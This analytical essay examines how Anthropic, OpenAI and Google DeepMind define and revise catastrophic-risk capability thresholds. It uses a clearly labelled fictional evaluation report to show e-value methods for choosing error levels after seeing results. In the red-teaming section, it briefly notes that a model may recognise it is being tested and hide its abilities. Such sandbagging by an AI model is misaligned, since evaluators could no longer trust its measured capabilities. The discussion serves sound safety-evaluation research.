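Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current in early December. It defines four capability thresholds. The threshold for known types of chemical and biological weapons covers AI systems that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. The policy doesn't quantify "significantly". The threshold for novel weapons includes rough figures: a team with millions of dollars, a pool of perhaps a few hundred specialists whose skills the model would replace, and harm at least on the scale of COVID-19. These figures describe the danger and can't be converted into a test score.

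Another threshold applies once widely trusted AI systems could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Only the threshold for automated research includes a number that Anthropic could compare with a measurement.

Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. Its own experts assess the evidence, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who implements the policy, make the final decision. The same two people propose changes to the policy, and the board approves the changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic has to publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect, so it can change a threshold without advance notice.

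OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is in its second version, from April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The framework has two levels, High and Critical. For hacking, a model is High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale operations, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". One way to reach Critical is to find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working exploits for them without human help.

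OpenAI had to apply the Critical level in August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the company had tested a model called Astra over the previous few days. Based on the results and expert assessments, it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. This is how a developer would report a failure to reject the null hypothesis that a model is dangerous. However, the definition of Critical does not include an error level or a score.

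Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April 2026, uses "critical capability levels" as its thresholds. In the previous version, a model reached the level for hacking if it gave enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The company starts with early-warning evaluations. Google DeepMind (2025) describes a broader assessment that builds on them and includes an explicit decision about whether the risk is acceptable. The newsletter article *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* concludes that the framework still depends on internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

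The wording of a threshold affects when safeguards start. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI defines its hacking levels by what a model can do, while Google DeepMind defines its level by the extra harm a model would cause. The same model could reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's. Anthropic has no hacking threshold. Version 2.2 of its policy listed hacking as a category but left the threshold undecided, and version 3.0 dropped the category. Anthropic still tests for hacking ability, but under its policy no result would require it to add safeguards.

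Some developers have committed to even less. Anterola and colleagues cite a METR survey of twelve published policies, of which nine contained capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development.

### Changes that followed the evidence

To show that a developer changed a rule because of evaluation results, an outsider needs to know when the rule changed and what the developer knew by then. Changelogs usually give the date. It is harder to find out what the developer knew, but Anthropic has described the order of events in two cases.

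The first dates from October 2024, when Anthropic reviewed a year under its original policy and listed four ways in which its evaluations had fallen short:

| Shortfall | Response |
|---|---|
| Anthropic finished its latest evaluations three days after a three-month deadline | It extended the interval to six months |
| It replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy with others | It stopped specifying evaluations in advance |
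| Tests in one area could not establish the required buffer, a sixfold scaling margin before a model became dangerous | It asked for informal estimates instead |
| Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability | It began tracking such gaps |

In three of the four cases, Anthropic loosened a rule after failing to meet it. This timing does not show that Anthropic disliked the results of the original tests. It believed the new autonomy tasks better measured the same standard, work that takes an expert two to eight hours. It also judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk. Only scores on the original tasks could show whether replacing them made a difference.

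The 2024 policy replaced prespecified tests with a requirement for an "affirmative case" that a model was far enough from each threshold. This put the burden of proof on showing safety, as a null hypothesis that the model is dangerous would. But staff could now decide which evidence made the case after seeing it.

The second case is version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not commit Anthropic to following the industry recommendations on its own.

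One reason Anthropic (2026) gave was that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic had also supported a large laboratory trial, but the evidence remained ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

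An evaluator who runs two hypothesis tests may be unable to reject either "the model is dangerous" or "the model is harmless". A rule fixed in advance would need to specify what happens in that case. Anthropic reports that it added safeguards in such cases, but that its uncertainty was a weak argument for persuading other companies and governments to act.

Version 3.0 came after the biology tests but before Anthropic's models reached the higher capability levels. Anthropic wanted to restructure the policy before then because it thought one company might be unable to provide the necessary safeguards alone. As an example, it cited a RAND report that called the highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible".

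### Changes whose timing is unclear

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its third AI Safety Level (ASL-3). The earlier version listed the threats that the standard had to withstand, and the only insiders it explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards later that month.

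The revision let Anthropic meet the same standard with less protection against its own staff, though it changed no capability threshold or score cut-off. Anthropic called the revision minor. It argued that the weapons risk came from large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) than through theft. It also said that few employees could steal the model. The argument may well be right. The timing is still uncomfortable, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic narrowed the standard because the standard was about to apply.

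A month earlier, OpenAI had changed its rules for releasing models. According to Fortune (2025), the company had previously said it would not release any model above "medium risk". Under the new version of its framework, it could release a "high risk" model if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger, and it would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. A developer can write this last rule in advance, but to apply it, the developer must judge how similar the rival's model is at a time when it already wants to release its own. The dates do not link this change to any particular test result.

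Anthropic revised its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons on 26 May 2026, to "better track the threat model of concern". The blogger Mowshowitz observes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the new wording covers only whether a model can substitute for scarce experts. He thinks this is a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring other routes to a weapon. A narrower definition makes it easier to conclude that a model is below the threshold, whatever the reason for adopting it.

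Google DeepMind has published four versions of its framework since May 2024. In September 2025 it said it had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest governance, and in April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in some areas. A reader would have to apply the old and new definitions to the same test results to tell whether such changes made the framework stricter.

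### The threshold for automated research

Anthropic's threshold for automated research and development (R&D) is the best-documented example, because it contains a number and several parties have tried to measure it. A model can meet it by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The threshold is also met if AI progress speeds up dramatically. This requires two conditions:

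1. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate. The comparison is with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and also with the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
2. It is plausible that the automation of research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that a continuing trend would probably bring even greater acceleration.

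To explain the doubling, Anthropic gives an example in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would fit two such years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain.

Anthropic revised this threshold twice in under five months. The February wording referred to compressing two years of progress from the 2018–2024 period into one, which could mean doubling either the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers. On 2 April Anthropic chose the rate of progress, which is more demanding because doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

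On 8 July Anthropic added that the threshold would not be met if the overall pace of progress was constant or slowing, even if progress was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI. It reasoned that the threshold should mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, whereas in this case the existing trend might just continue. Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

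Both revisions resolved an ambiguity in a way that made the threshold harder to reach. The July revision took effect a week before 15 July, the coverage date of the next risk report. But it is hard to say what setting this threshold "before the results" would mean, because Anthropic can watch its own rate of progress continuously. At any point in 2026, it probably knew roughly how close it was to the threshold.

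In the public version of the August report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

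METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Readers cannot check much of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from other developers.

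Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR also estimated capabilities were improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The baseline differs somewhat from Anthropic's, but the interval is much wider than the gap between 1.97 and 2. In Anthropic's example, where a normal year brings a ninefold gain, a factor of 1.3 means a gain of about 17-fold and a factor of 3 means 729-fold, while factors of 1.97 and 2 mean gains of about 76-fold and 81-fold.

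The estimate is too uncertain to reject either the null hypothesis that the factor is at least 2 or the null hypothesis that it is below 2. The conclusion therefore depends on which one the company has to disprove. Under version 3.4, the threshold counts as met if Anthropic determines that it is, so an inconclusive result leaves the company below it. The 2024 policy had the opposite default, because Anthropic had to show that its models were far enough away. This change in the burden of proof could matter more than any adjustment to the factor of 2.

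In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic said that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in an amended prospectus for investors, it said that Anthropic had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026) argues in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about the direction of the company's research. The policy's wording, "observes or expects", allows this, and it also means that no test of a current model can rule the threshold out by itself.

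Anthropic declared the threshold met four months after narrowing it, which counts against the suspicion that it changed the wording to avoid ever crossing it. Crossing the threshold makes an outside review compulsory if the public risk report is heavily redacted, but it does not automatically stop development. Anthropic has committed to delaying development if it has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It has also committed to a delay if all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and its own protections are weaker than theirs.

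### The case for revising thresholds

The strongest reason for revising a threshold is that tests can become saturated, meaning that models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates safe models from dangerous ones. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability were saturated. A developer that kept using such tests because it had promised to could not tell from the results whether a model was safe.

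Tests specified in advance can also be wrong from the start. When Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in 2024, it argued that predefined tests might miss new risks or be stricter than the danger required. Its most accurate tests changed so often that it was impractical for the board to approve them in advance.

Saturation can also make a developer more cautious. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the research threshold then in force, but said that ruling out a crossing required judgements "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so the extra scrutiny no longer depended on the threshold. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 risk report, found that Anthropic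 had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

These are good reasons to replace tests but weaker reasons to rewrite the capability threshold. If a model passes every available biology test, the developer needs harder tests but can keep the same description of the ability that would make the model dangerous.

Competition is another reason. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its influence. This argument may justify releasing a model despite the risk, but it doesn't affect whether the model is dangerous. Anthropic partly respects this distinction, since it has promised to say when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. A developer could do the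 same with its thresholds by reporting that a model has crossed one and separately explaining why it intends to release the model anyway.

### The case against

Mowshowitz expects developers to take their thresholds seriously but not literally. If a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, he predicts that the company will change the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. If a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold, he expects the company to act as if the model had crossed it. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions so far.

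He still wants companies to honour a threshold even when they think a particular crossing should not count. The original idea was to agree in advance what a company would do if a threshold was crossed, and companies in a hurry to release a model will find reasons for an exception. He does not want to forbid all loosening, because companies would never set strict thresholds if they could not relax them later. But he thinks loosening should be much harder than it is now, especially in response to a pending event, and that companies should make some real sacrifices to keep their word.

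Other critics are concerned about vagueness. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the 2025 version "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance. Anterola and colleagues argue that developers have set thresholds ad hoc and with little justification, and often rely on private tests. A company can then claim to meet standards similar to its competitors' while using weaker ones, which pressures the others to follow.

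GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, sees merit on both sides of the debate about version 3.0. It says that a company does better to be honest about its constraints than to make promises it won't keep, but that other developers may use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

The direction of a change seems to matter more than its timing. A developer cannot increase the chance of clearing a dangerous model by adding a condition for clearance after seeing the results, as long as it keeps all the old ones. Anthropic's extra sabotage reports were a change of this kind. But a developer that loosens a condition late may be doing so because the model failed. A policy could therefore allow stricter conditions at any time but apply looser ones only to models the developer has not yet tested. Such a policy would have allowed the extra reports, but it would have delayed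 the narrower security standard of May 2025 if testing of the new model had already begun. It would work less well for the research threshold, where each model adds to a trend the developer is already watching.

### Turning words into numbers

Anterola and colleagues propose replacing different verbal thresholds with common minimum ones that outsiders could check. For misuse, they measure danger by expected harm. They divide the risk into pathways, such as different kinds of attack by different kinds of attacker, and calculate for each pathway:

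expected harm = number of attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success.

The harm due to AI is the total harm with AI minus the total harm without it. This difference is then multiplied by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through the developer's own servers and lower for restricted access. It can exceed 1 if anyone can download the model.

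Suppose attackers would make 1,000 attempts a year without AI, each with a 2% chance of success, and each success would cause a million dollars of damage. The expected harm is 20 million dollars a year. If AI raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the chance of success to 3%, the expected harm rises to 45 million, so AI adds 25 million. If restricting access multiplies the added harm by 0.4, AI adds 10 million instead.

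This would make thresholds easier to compare, but a developer could still choose values after seeing its results. A company that had to stay below 15 million dollars could see that it would fail with a factor of 0.7 and pass by arguing for 0.4. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their values are illustrative and that the evidence for the release factors is the weakest part of the model. Even their starting figure for worldwide damage from cybercrime, 500 billion dollars a year, has a 90% interval from 100 billion to a trillion. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose any number. They consider automated research easier because they can define its threshold by the observed rate of progress. They think a common minimum there could already cover the wording of all three companies. The dispute over Anthropic's factor of 2 suggests that companies and their critics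 could agree on the definition and still disagree about a lot.

### What laws and standards require

In the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, developers promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. The commitments are voluntary, but governments have since turned parts of them into law.

California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This gives outsiders a date and a reason for each material change, but the law does not require developers to fix their thresholds before testing. As Anterola and colleagues note, both SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk as one that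 could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than a billion dollars in damage. These figures describe the harm, so developers still have to decide which test scores would indicate such a risk. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning in its policy and addresses the legal definition in separate documents.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more specific. Developers that sign it agree to define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They also agree to leave a safety margin for uncertainty in their evaluations, and to record how and why they change their frameworks. A safety margin serves some of the same purpose as an error level, since it makes a dangerous model less likely to pass. But the Code does not specify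 how large the margin must be or what probability of error it should achieve.

OpenAI addresses both sets of rules in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has a section on how the company updates the framework and approves changes.

The STREAM reporting standard comes closest to what a statistician would want, because it has a rule that developers disclose when they set their score ranges. The standard is voluntary, and a developer that discloses setting a range after the evaluation still meets that rule. Readers would then know that the range was set late, but they would need the original scores to work out what difference it made.

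## A safety evaluation report with levels chosen after the results

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind attach no error level to their capability thresholds, so the report and test scores described here are fictional. A developer tests a model in four risk areas: biological weapons, chemical weapons, hacking and unsupervised work. In each area, the developer draws 50 tasks independently from a large pool. The null hypothesis is that the model would succeed on at least 20% of the tasks in that pool, so rejecting it clears the model in that area.

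Before testing, the developer writes down the tasks, the scoring rules, the 20% cut-off and the bet behind its e-values. It chooses the error level and the list of cleared areas after seeing the scores.

### The bet and the scores

The developer bets on a true success rate of 5%. Its stake shrinks to a quarter (0.05/0.20) whenever the model succeeds and grows by a factor of 1.1875 (0.95/0.80) whenever the model fails. After k successes in 50 tasks, the e-value is

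e = (0.05/0.20)^k × (0.95/0.80)^(50−k).

The null hypothesis allows every success rate from 20% to 100%, so for the e-value to be valid, the stake must not grow on average at any of these rates. If the true rate is p, the average multiplier per task is 0.25p + 1.1875(1 − p), or 1.1875 − 0.9375p. This is exactly 1 at a rate of 20% and lower at any higher rate. Because the tasks are independent, the expected e-value is the average multiplier raised to the power of 50, which is 1 at a rate of 20%, about 0.09 at 25% and about 0.007 at 30%. The e-value is therefore valid for the whole null hypothesis.

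The scores come out as follows:

| Risk area | Successes in 50 | Ordinary p-value | e-value | Post hoc p-value (1/e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 2 | 0.0013 | 239 | 0.004 |
| Chemical weapons | 3 | 0.0057 | 50.3 | 0.020 |
| Hacking | 4 | 0.0185 | 10.6 | 0.094 |
| Unsupervised work | 5 | 0.048 | 2.23 | 0.45 |

All four p-values are below 0.05, but only two of the e-values reach 20, the value needed to reject a single hypothesis at level 0.05. With four successes in hacking, the p-value is 0.0185, but the e-value supports a rejection only at a level of 0.094 or higher.

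### What a higher level buys

The developer now applies closed e-BH, which checks a proposed list of clearances against every combination of areas in which the model might really be dangerous. Vovk's algorithm gives the lowest level available for each length of list. Plain e-BH is shown for comparison:

| Areas cleared | Closed e-BH | e-BH |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.013 | 0.017 |
| Biology, chemistry | 0.024 | 0.040 |
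| Biology, chemistry, hacking | 0.052 | 0.126 |
| All four | 0.112 | 0.449 |

At a level of 0.05, the developer can clear biology and chemistry. That list needs a level of only 0.024, so 0.024 is the level to report. Adding hacking would require a level just above 0.05. The strictest check on the list of three is the case where the model is dangerous in both hacking and unsupervised work. One of the three areas on the list would then be wrongly cleared, and the average e-value of hacking and unsupervised work is 6.4, so the level has to be at least (1/3)/6.4, or about 0.052.

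Raising the level from 0.05 to 0.052 therefore allows one more clearance. The fourth clearance requires a level of 0.112, because if the model is dangerous only in unsupervised work, a quarter of the full list is wrong and the relevant e-value is 2.23.

If the developer includes hacking, it could write in its report: "We clear the model for biological weapons, chemical weapons and hacking at a level of 0.052. We chose the level and the list after seeing the results. Under our method, the share of clearances that are false, divided by the reported level, has an expected value of at most 1."

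The report could not say that the model has a 5.2% chance of being dangerous in a cleared area, because the calculation uses no prior probabilities. It also could not quote 0.052 for hacking alone, because hacking on a list by itself needs a level of 0.156. This higher figure is the relevant one for a reader who cares mainly about hacking.

The 0.052 is an FDR level, not an FWER level. The same e-values give post hoc FWER levels of 0.013, 0.048, 0.156 and 0.449 for the four lists. A two-tier report could therefore clear biology and chemistry at an FWER level of 0.048 and add hacking at an FDR level of 0.052.

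Readers would need many reports to see the guarantee hold. Vovk gives a bound for a long series of studies in which every study that clears anything reports a level no lower than some floor. With a floor of 0.05, it takes 160 studies for the bound to ensure, with 95% probability, that the average ratio of false clearances to reported level is below 2. No developer publishes anywhere near that many comparable reports. Choosing the level late does not cause this weakness, since a level fixed at 0.05 in advance also requires 160 studies.

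### What the developer gave up

If the developer had committed to 0.05 before testing, it could have cleared all four areas using the ordinary p-values. BH would have cleared them because the largest p-value, 0.048, is below 0.05. Holm's method, which controls the FWER under any dependence between the areas, would also have cleared them. It compares the sorted p-values with 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05 (0.05 divided by 4, 3, 2 and 1), and all four pass.

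With e-values, the developer clears only two areas at 0.05, but it can still change the level afterwards.

Part of the loss comes from the particular bet. A bet on 5% pays well when the model succeeds on two or three tasks out of 50 and badly when it succeeds on five. These are the closed e-BH levels for the same scores under three different bets:

| Areas cleared | Bet on 5% | Bet on 10% | Half the stake on each |
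|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.013 | 0.033 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0.024 | 0.032 | 0.026 |
| 3 | 0.052 | 0.038 | 0.040 |
| 4 | 0.112 | 0.049 | 0.060 |

A developer that had bet on 10% could clear all four areas at 0.049 without fixing the level in advance. But a developer cannot switch to that bet after seeing the scores. Splitting the stake is sensible for a developer that does not know how well its model will do. It clears three areas at 0.040 and always does nearly as well as the better of the two bets.

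The bet also gives a dishonest developer a new way to manipulate the report. The developer could calculate all three columns, report the one it liked best and describe that bet as the original plan. With e-values, the developer doesn't have to register its error level in advance, but outsiders still need a dated record of the bet to trust the result.

### Moving the score cut-off

Unsupervised work is the weakest of the four areas, and the developer may be tempted to solve the problem by changing the 20% cut-off. At 25%, the e-value for five successes becomes

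(0.05/0.25)^5 × (0.95/0.75)^45, or about 13.3.

Moving the cut-off to 25% lowers the post hoc p-value from 0.45 to 0.075. But it also changes the hypothesis, so the developer now has evidence only that the true success rate is below 25%. If the danger begins at 20%, a model with a true rate of 22% is dangerous, even though it is correct to say that its rate is below 25%. The error level covers only false statements, so it does not include the mistake of treating this model as safe.

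Statisticians have a similar problem in equivalence testing, where the aim is to show that an effect is smaller than some margin, for instance that a generic drug differs only negligibly from the original. Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, argue that researchers can rarely give an objective reason for their margin. They recommend reporting the smallest margin that the data support, which amounts to an upper confidence bound. For the fictional report the bounds would be:

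| Risk area | Successes in 50 | Ordinary 95% upper bound | Upper bound from the e-value at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 2 | 12.1% | 14.7% |
| Chemical weapons | 3 | 14.8% | 17.8% |
| Hacking | 4 | 17.4% | 21.6% |
| Unsupervised work | 5 | 19.9% | 26.0% |

An ordinary bound at a fixed level can be used with any cut-off. A reader who thinks the danger begins at 15% can see that biology and chemistry pass and hacking does not, and the developer gains nothing by moving the cut-off. The 95% confidence level applies to each area separately. For all four bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, the developer could calculate each at 98.75%, which would make them somewhat higher.

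An ordinary bound does not allow the developer to browse through different confidence levels and pick one. Koobs and Koning show that e-values do. The developer calculates an e-value for every cut-off, using the same bet throughout, and may claim that the rate is below a given cut-off at any level down to 1/e. With five successes it could claim a rate below 20% at a level of 0.45, below 25% at 0.075 or below 30% at 0.008. It may choose among these after seeing the score, for the following reason:

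1. If the claim is false, the true rate is at or above the chosen cut-off.
2. The e-value never falls as the cut-off rises. (With the bet on 5% this holds above the observed success rate, which covers every claim of interest.) So the e-value at the true rate is at least as large as the one the developer used.
3. The e-value at the true rate has an expected value of at most 1, so the expected ratio of error to level is at most 1 too.

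This freedom applies to one area at a time and does not extend to closed e-BH. If the developer moves the cut-off for unsupervised work to 25% and leaves the others at 20%, the level for clearing biology, chemistry and hacking drops from 0.052 to 0.031 without any new evidence about those three areas. Closed e-BH averages e-values across areas, so an e-value inflated by a generous cut-off lets the others be cleared at a lower level. Plain e-BH avoids this problem because each cleared area's own e-value must reach the threshold. With the new cut-off, it clears all four areas at 0.094, and the guarantee still holds at that level.

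Koobs and Koning argue for bounds because people can use them to make decisions. Suppose the loss from each possible decision never falls as the true rate rises. Then, with 95% probability, the loss from someone's decision is no greater than it would be if the true rate equaled the bound, even if the decision depends on the data. Their example is a regulator who has to recommend how much of a food people should eat when it contains an uncertain amount of a harmful substance. A test at a single fixed margin gives the regulator all the relevant information only if the harm jumps at that margin and is constant on either side.

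An AI developer's obligations jump at a capability threshold, because crossing it triggers stronger safeguards. The harm probably rises more gradually. A fixed cut-off is therefore suited to deciding whether the developer has to act under its own policy, while a bound is more useful to a government or customer deciding how worried to be.

Other statisticians have objected to treating such bounds as confirmatory evidence. According to Koobs and Koning, Campbell and Gustafson pointed out in 2021 that the data always reject the hypothesis attached to the reported margin, because that is how the analyst found the margin. Ng argued in 2003 that an identical experiment would reject the same hypothesis only half the time. Koobs and Koning reply that methods should be compared by how well they support decisions, not by the error rate for that hypothesis. Drug regulators have not adopted this view,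 and a 2025 draft from the European Medicines Agency keeps the fixed margin.

The reply is convincing on the statistics, but a bound of 19.9% or 26.0% on a set of tasks doesn't establish which success rate is safe. Someone has to work out what an attacker could do with a model that completes a fifth of these tasks. A developer that does this only after seeing the bound will be tempted to conclude that the danger starts slightly above that bound.

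### Harms that should almost never happen

A cut-off of 20% makes sense for difficult tasks that a weak model usually fails. For dangerous requests, such as those for detailed instructions for making a nerve agent, the developer would want a far lower cut-off, and the null hypothesis might be that the model gives a harmful response to at least 1% of them.

In this case, the developer can choose the level after seeing the results without needing more clean responses than an ordinary test. It bets that there will be no harmful responses. Its stake grows by a factor of 1/0.99 after each clean response and falls to zero at the first harmful one. After the 299 clean responses that an ordinary test needs, the e-value is 1 divided by the ordinary p-value of 0.0495, or about 20.2. The e-value is this large because the developer staked everything on seeing no harmful responses. The developer can therefore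 report 0.0495 without having named a level beforehand.

The drawback is that the test fails after one harmful response, however many clean ones follow. With a bet on a rate of 0.1%, the test can still succeed after a harmful response. Reaching an e-value of 20 then takes 332 clean responses instead of 299, and if one of the 332 is harmful, the developer can continue and reach 20 after 587 responses in total. An ordinary test at the 0.05 level that allows for one harmful response from the start needs 473 responses.

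The numbers grow quickly as the harm becomes rarer. Kaur extends the calculation behind the figure of 299 to lower rates, again with less than a 5% chance of a false clearance:

| Harm rate to rule out | Clean responses needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 |

Kaur compared these requirements with eight widely used test suites. Seven are large enough for a rate of 1%, but even the largest, with 2,100 prompts, is too small for 0.1%. If no one can run more than 100,000 independent trials, the 5% standard can't be met for rates below about 0.003%. Kaur also considered a much weaker standard, under which a clean result only has to double the odds that the model has half the feared rate. Even this standard can't be met for rates below about 0.0014%.

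Whatever bet or level the evaluator chooses, the e-value for a clean result cannot exceed 1 divided by the probability of a clean result under the null hypothesis. For a rate of 0.001% and 100,000 trials, that maximum is about 2.7, which supports a clearance only at a level of 0.37 or higher. Kaur concludes that evaluators should stop asking for larger benchmarks in such areas and look for other kinds of evidence. The argument depends on assumed rates, since nobody has good estimates of the true rates for the most catastrophic harms.

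The responses also need to be independent, but benchmarks often contain many prompts written from the same template, and a model that refuses one will tend to refuse the others. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the usual correction divides the sample size by 1.9, so about 570 responses are needed to match 299 independent ones. E-values do not help either, because multiplying the stake from one response to the next assumes the same independence.

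Skilled attackers can make each trial more informative. In Kaur's illustration, a red-teaming campaign, an organised attempt to provoke harmful behaviour, succeeds 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. A campaign is therefore nine times as likely to fail against the acceptable model as against the dangerous one. In the terms used here, each failed campaign gives an e-value of 9, and two independent ones give 81, enough for a level of about 0.012. Kaur estimates that a fixed benchmark for a 0.1% harm rate needs roughly 4,400 prompts to match one such campaign.

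However, the evaluators must know the 90% figure. They can estimate it by running the same campaign against a reference model that is known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the result. The estimate will be too high if the new model recognises that it is being tested and hides what it can do. The whole campaign counts as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last reply.

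Developers who test an attack step by step face a related difficulty. According to *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), an evaluator can use a record of no successes to bound the risk of a complete multi-step campaign only if they also have a model of how much each failure sets the attack back.

### E-values in AI evaluation today

Researchers already use e-values to evaluate AI systems, but mostly to stop testing early rather than to choose the error level after seeing the results. Someone who bets on one observation after another has a running total, called an e-process. If the bets are fair, that total is a valid e-value whenever she stops. Its highest point so far is not an e-value, because she can identify the peak only by looking back. The peak has a weaker guarantee, which is that if the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the total ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. A method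 that rejects because the total once reached 20 therefore needs a level fixed in advance, while a method that uses the total at the moment of stopping can leave the level open.

*E-Scores for (In)Correctness Assessment of Generative Model Outputs* (Dhillon, Pandeva and colleagues, 2025) presents a method designed for choosing the error level after seeing the results. Each partial answer from a language model gets a score that is low when the answer is probably correct. A user keeps the answers whose scores are at or below some tolerance, and an error means keeping at least one wrong answer. Suppose the user sets the tolerance at 0.1, then notices that the same answers would have passed at 0.01 and would like to claim the stricter figure. With scores based on p-values, that would be α-hacking. Dhillon and colleagues instead use the reciprocal of an e-value, which they compute by comparing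 the new answer with wrong answers to past questions.

They tested this on ProcessBench, a collection of mathematical solutions by 12 open models in which human experts have marked the first mistake. They split the data at random 100 times, using half as past cases and half as new ones. With e-values, the average ratio of error to tolerance stayed at or below 1 under both strategies they tried for choosing the level late. With p-values, it exceeded 1 except when the user kept no answers. The results were similar for a second data set, where an answer counted as correct if it had high ratings for qualities such as honesty. In each case the null hypothesis is that the answer is wrong, so rejecting it is reassuring, as in the fictional report. The guarantee depends on the past and new questions being exchangeable, which is easier to arrange for a mathematics benchmark than for a new and more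 capable model.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for auditors who choose each test case after seeing earlier results. The auditor runs two tests at the same time. The first null hypothesis is that the system meets a target score in every subgroup that makes up at least 5% of cases, and rejecting it raises an alarm. The second is that the auditor's search will find a failing subgroup, and rejecting it means the system has passed this particular audit. The auditor stops when either test's e-process reaches 20.

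The two tests are not symmetrical. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can usefully reject the second hypothesis before the auditor has used up a budget set in advance, because an auditor who has found nothing might still succeed on the next attempt. They also found that weak auditors often passed systems with real faults. These verdicts were formally correct, since those auditors would have found nothing, but a reader could easily take them as proof that the systems were sound.

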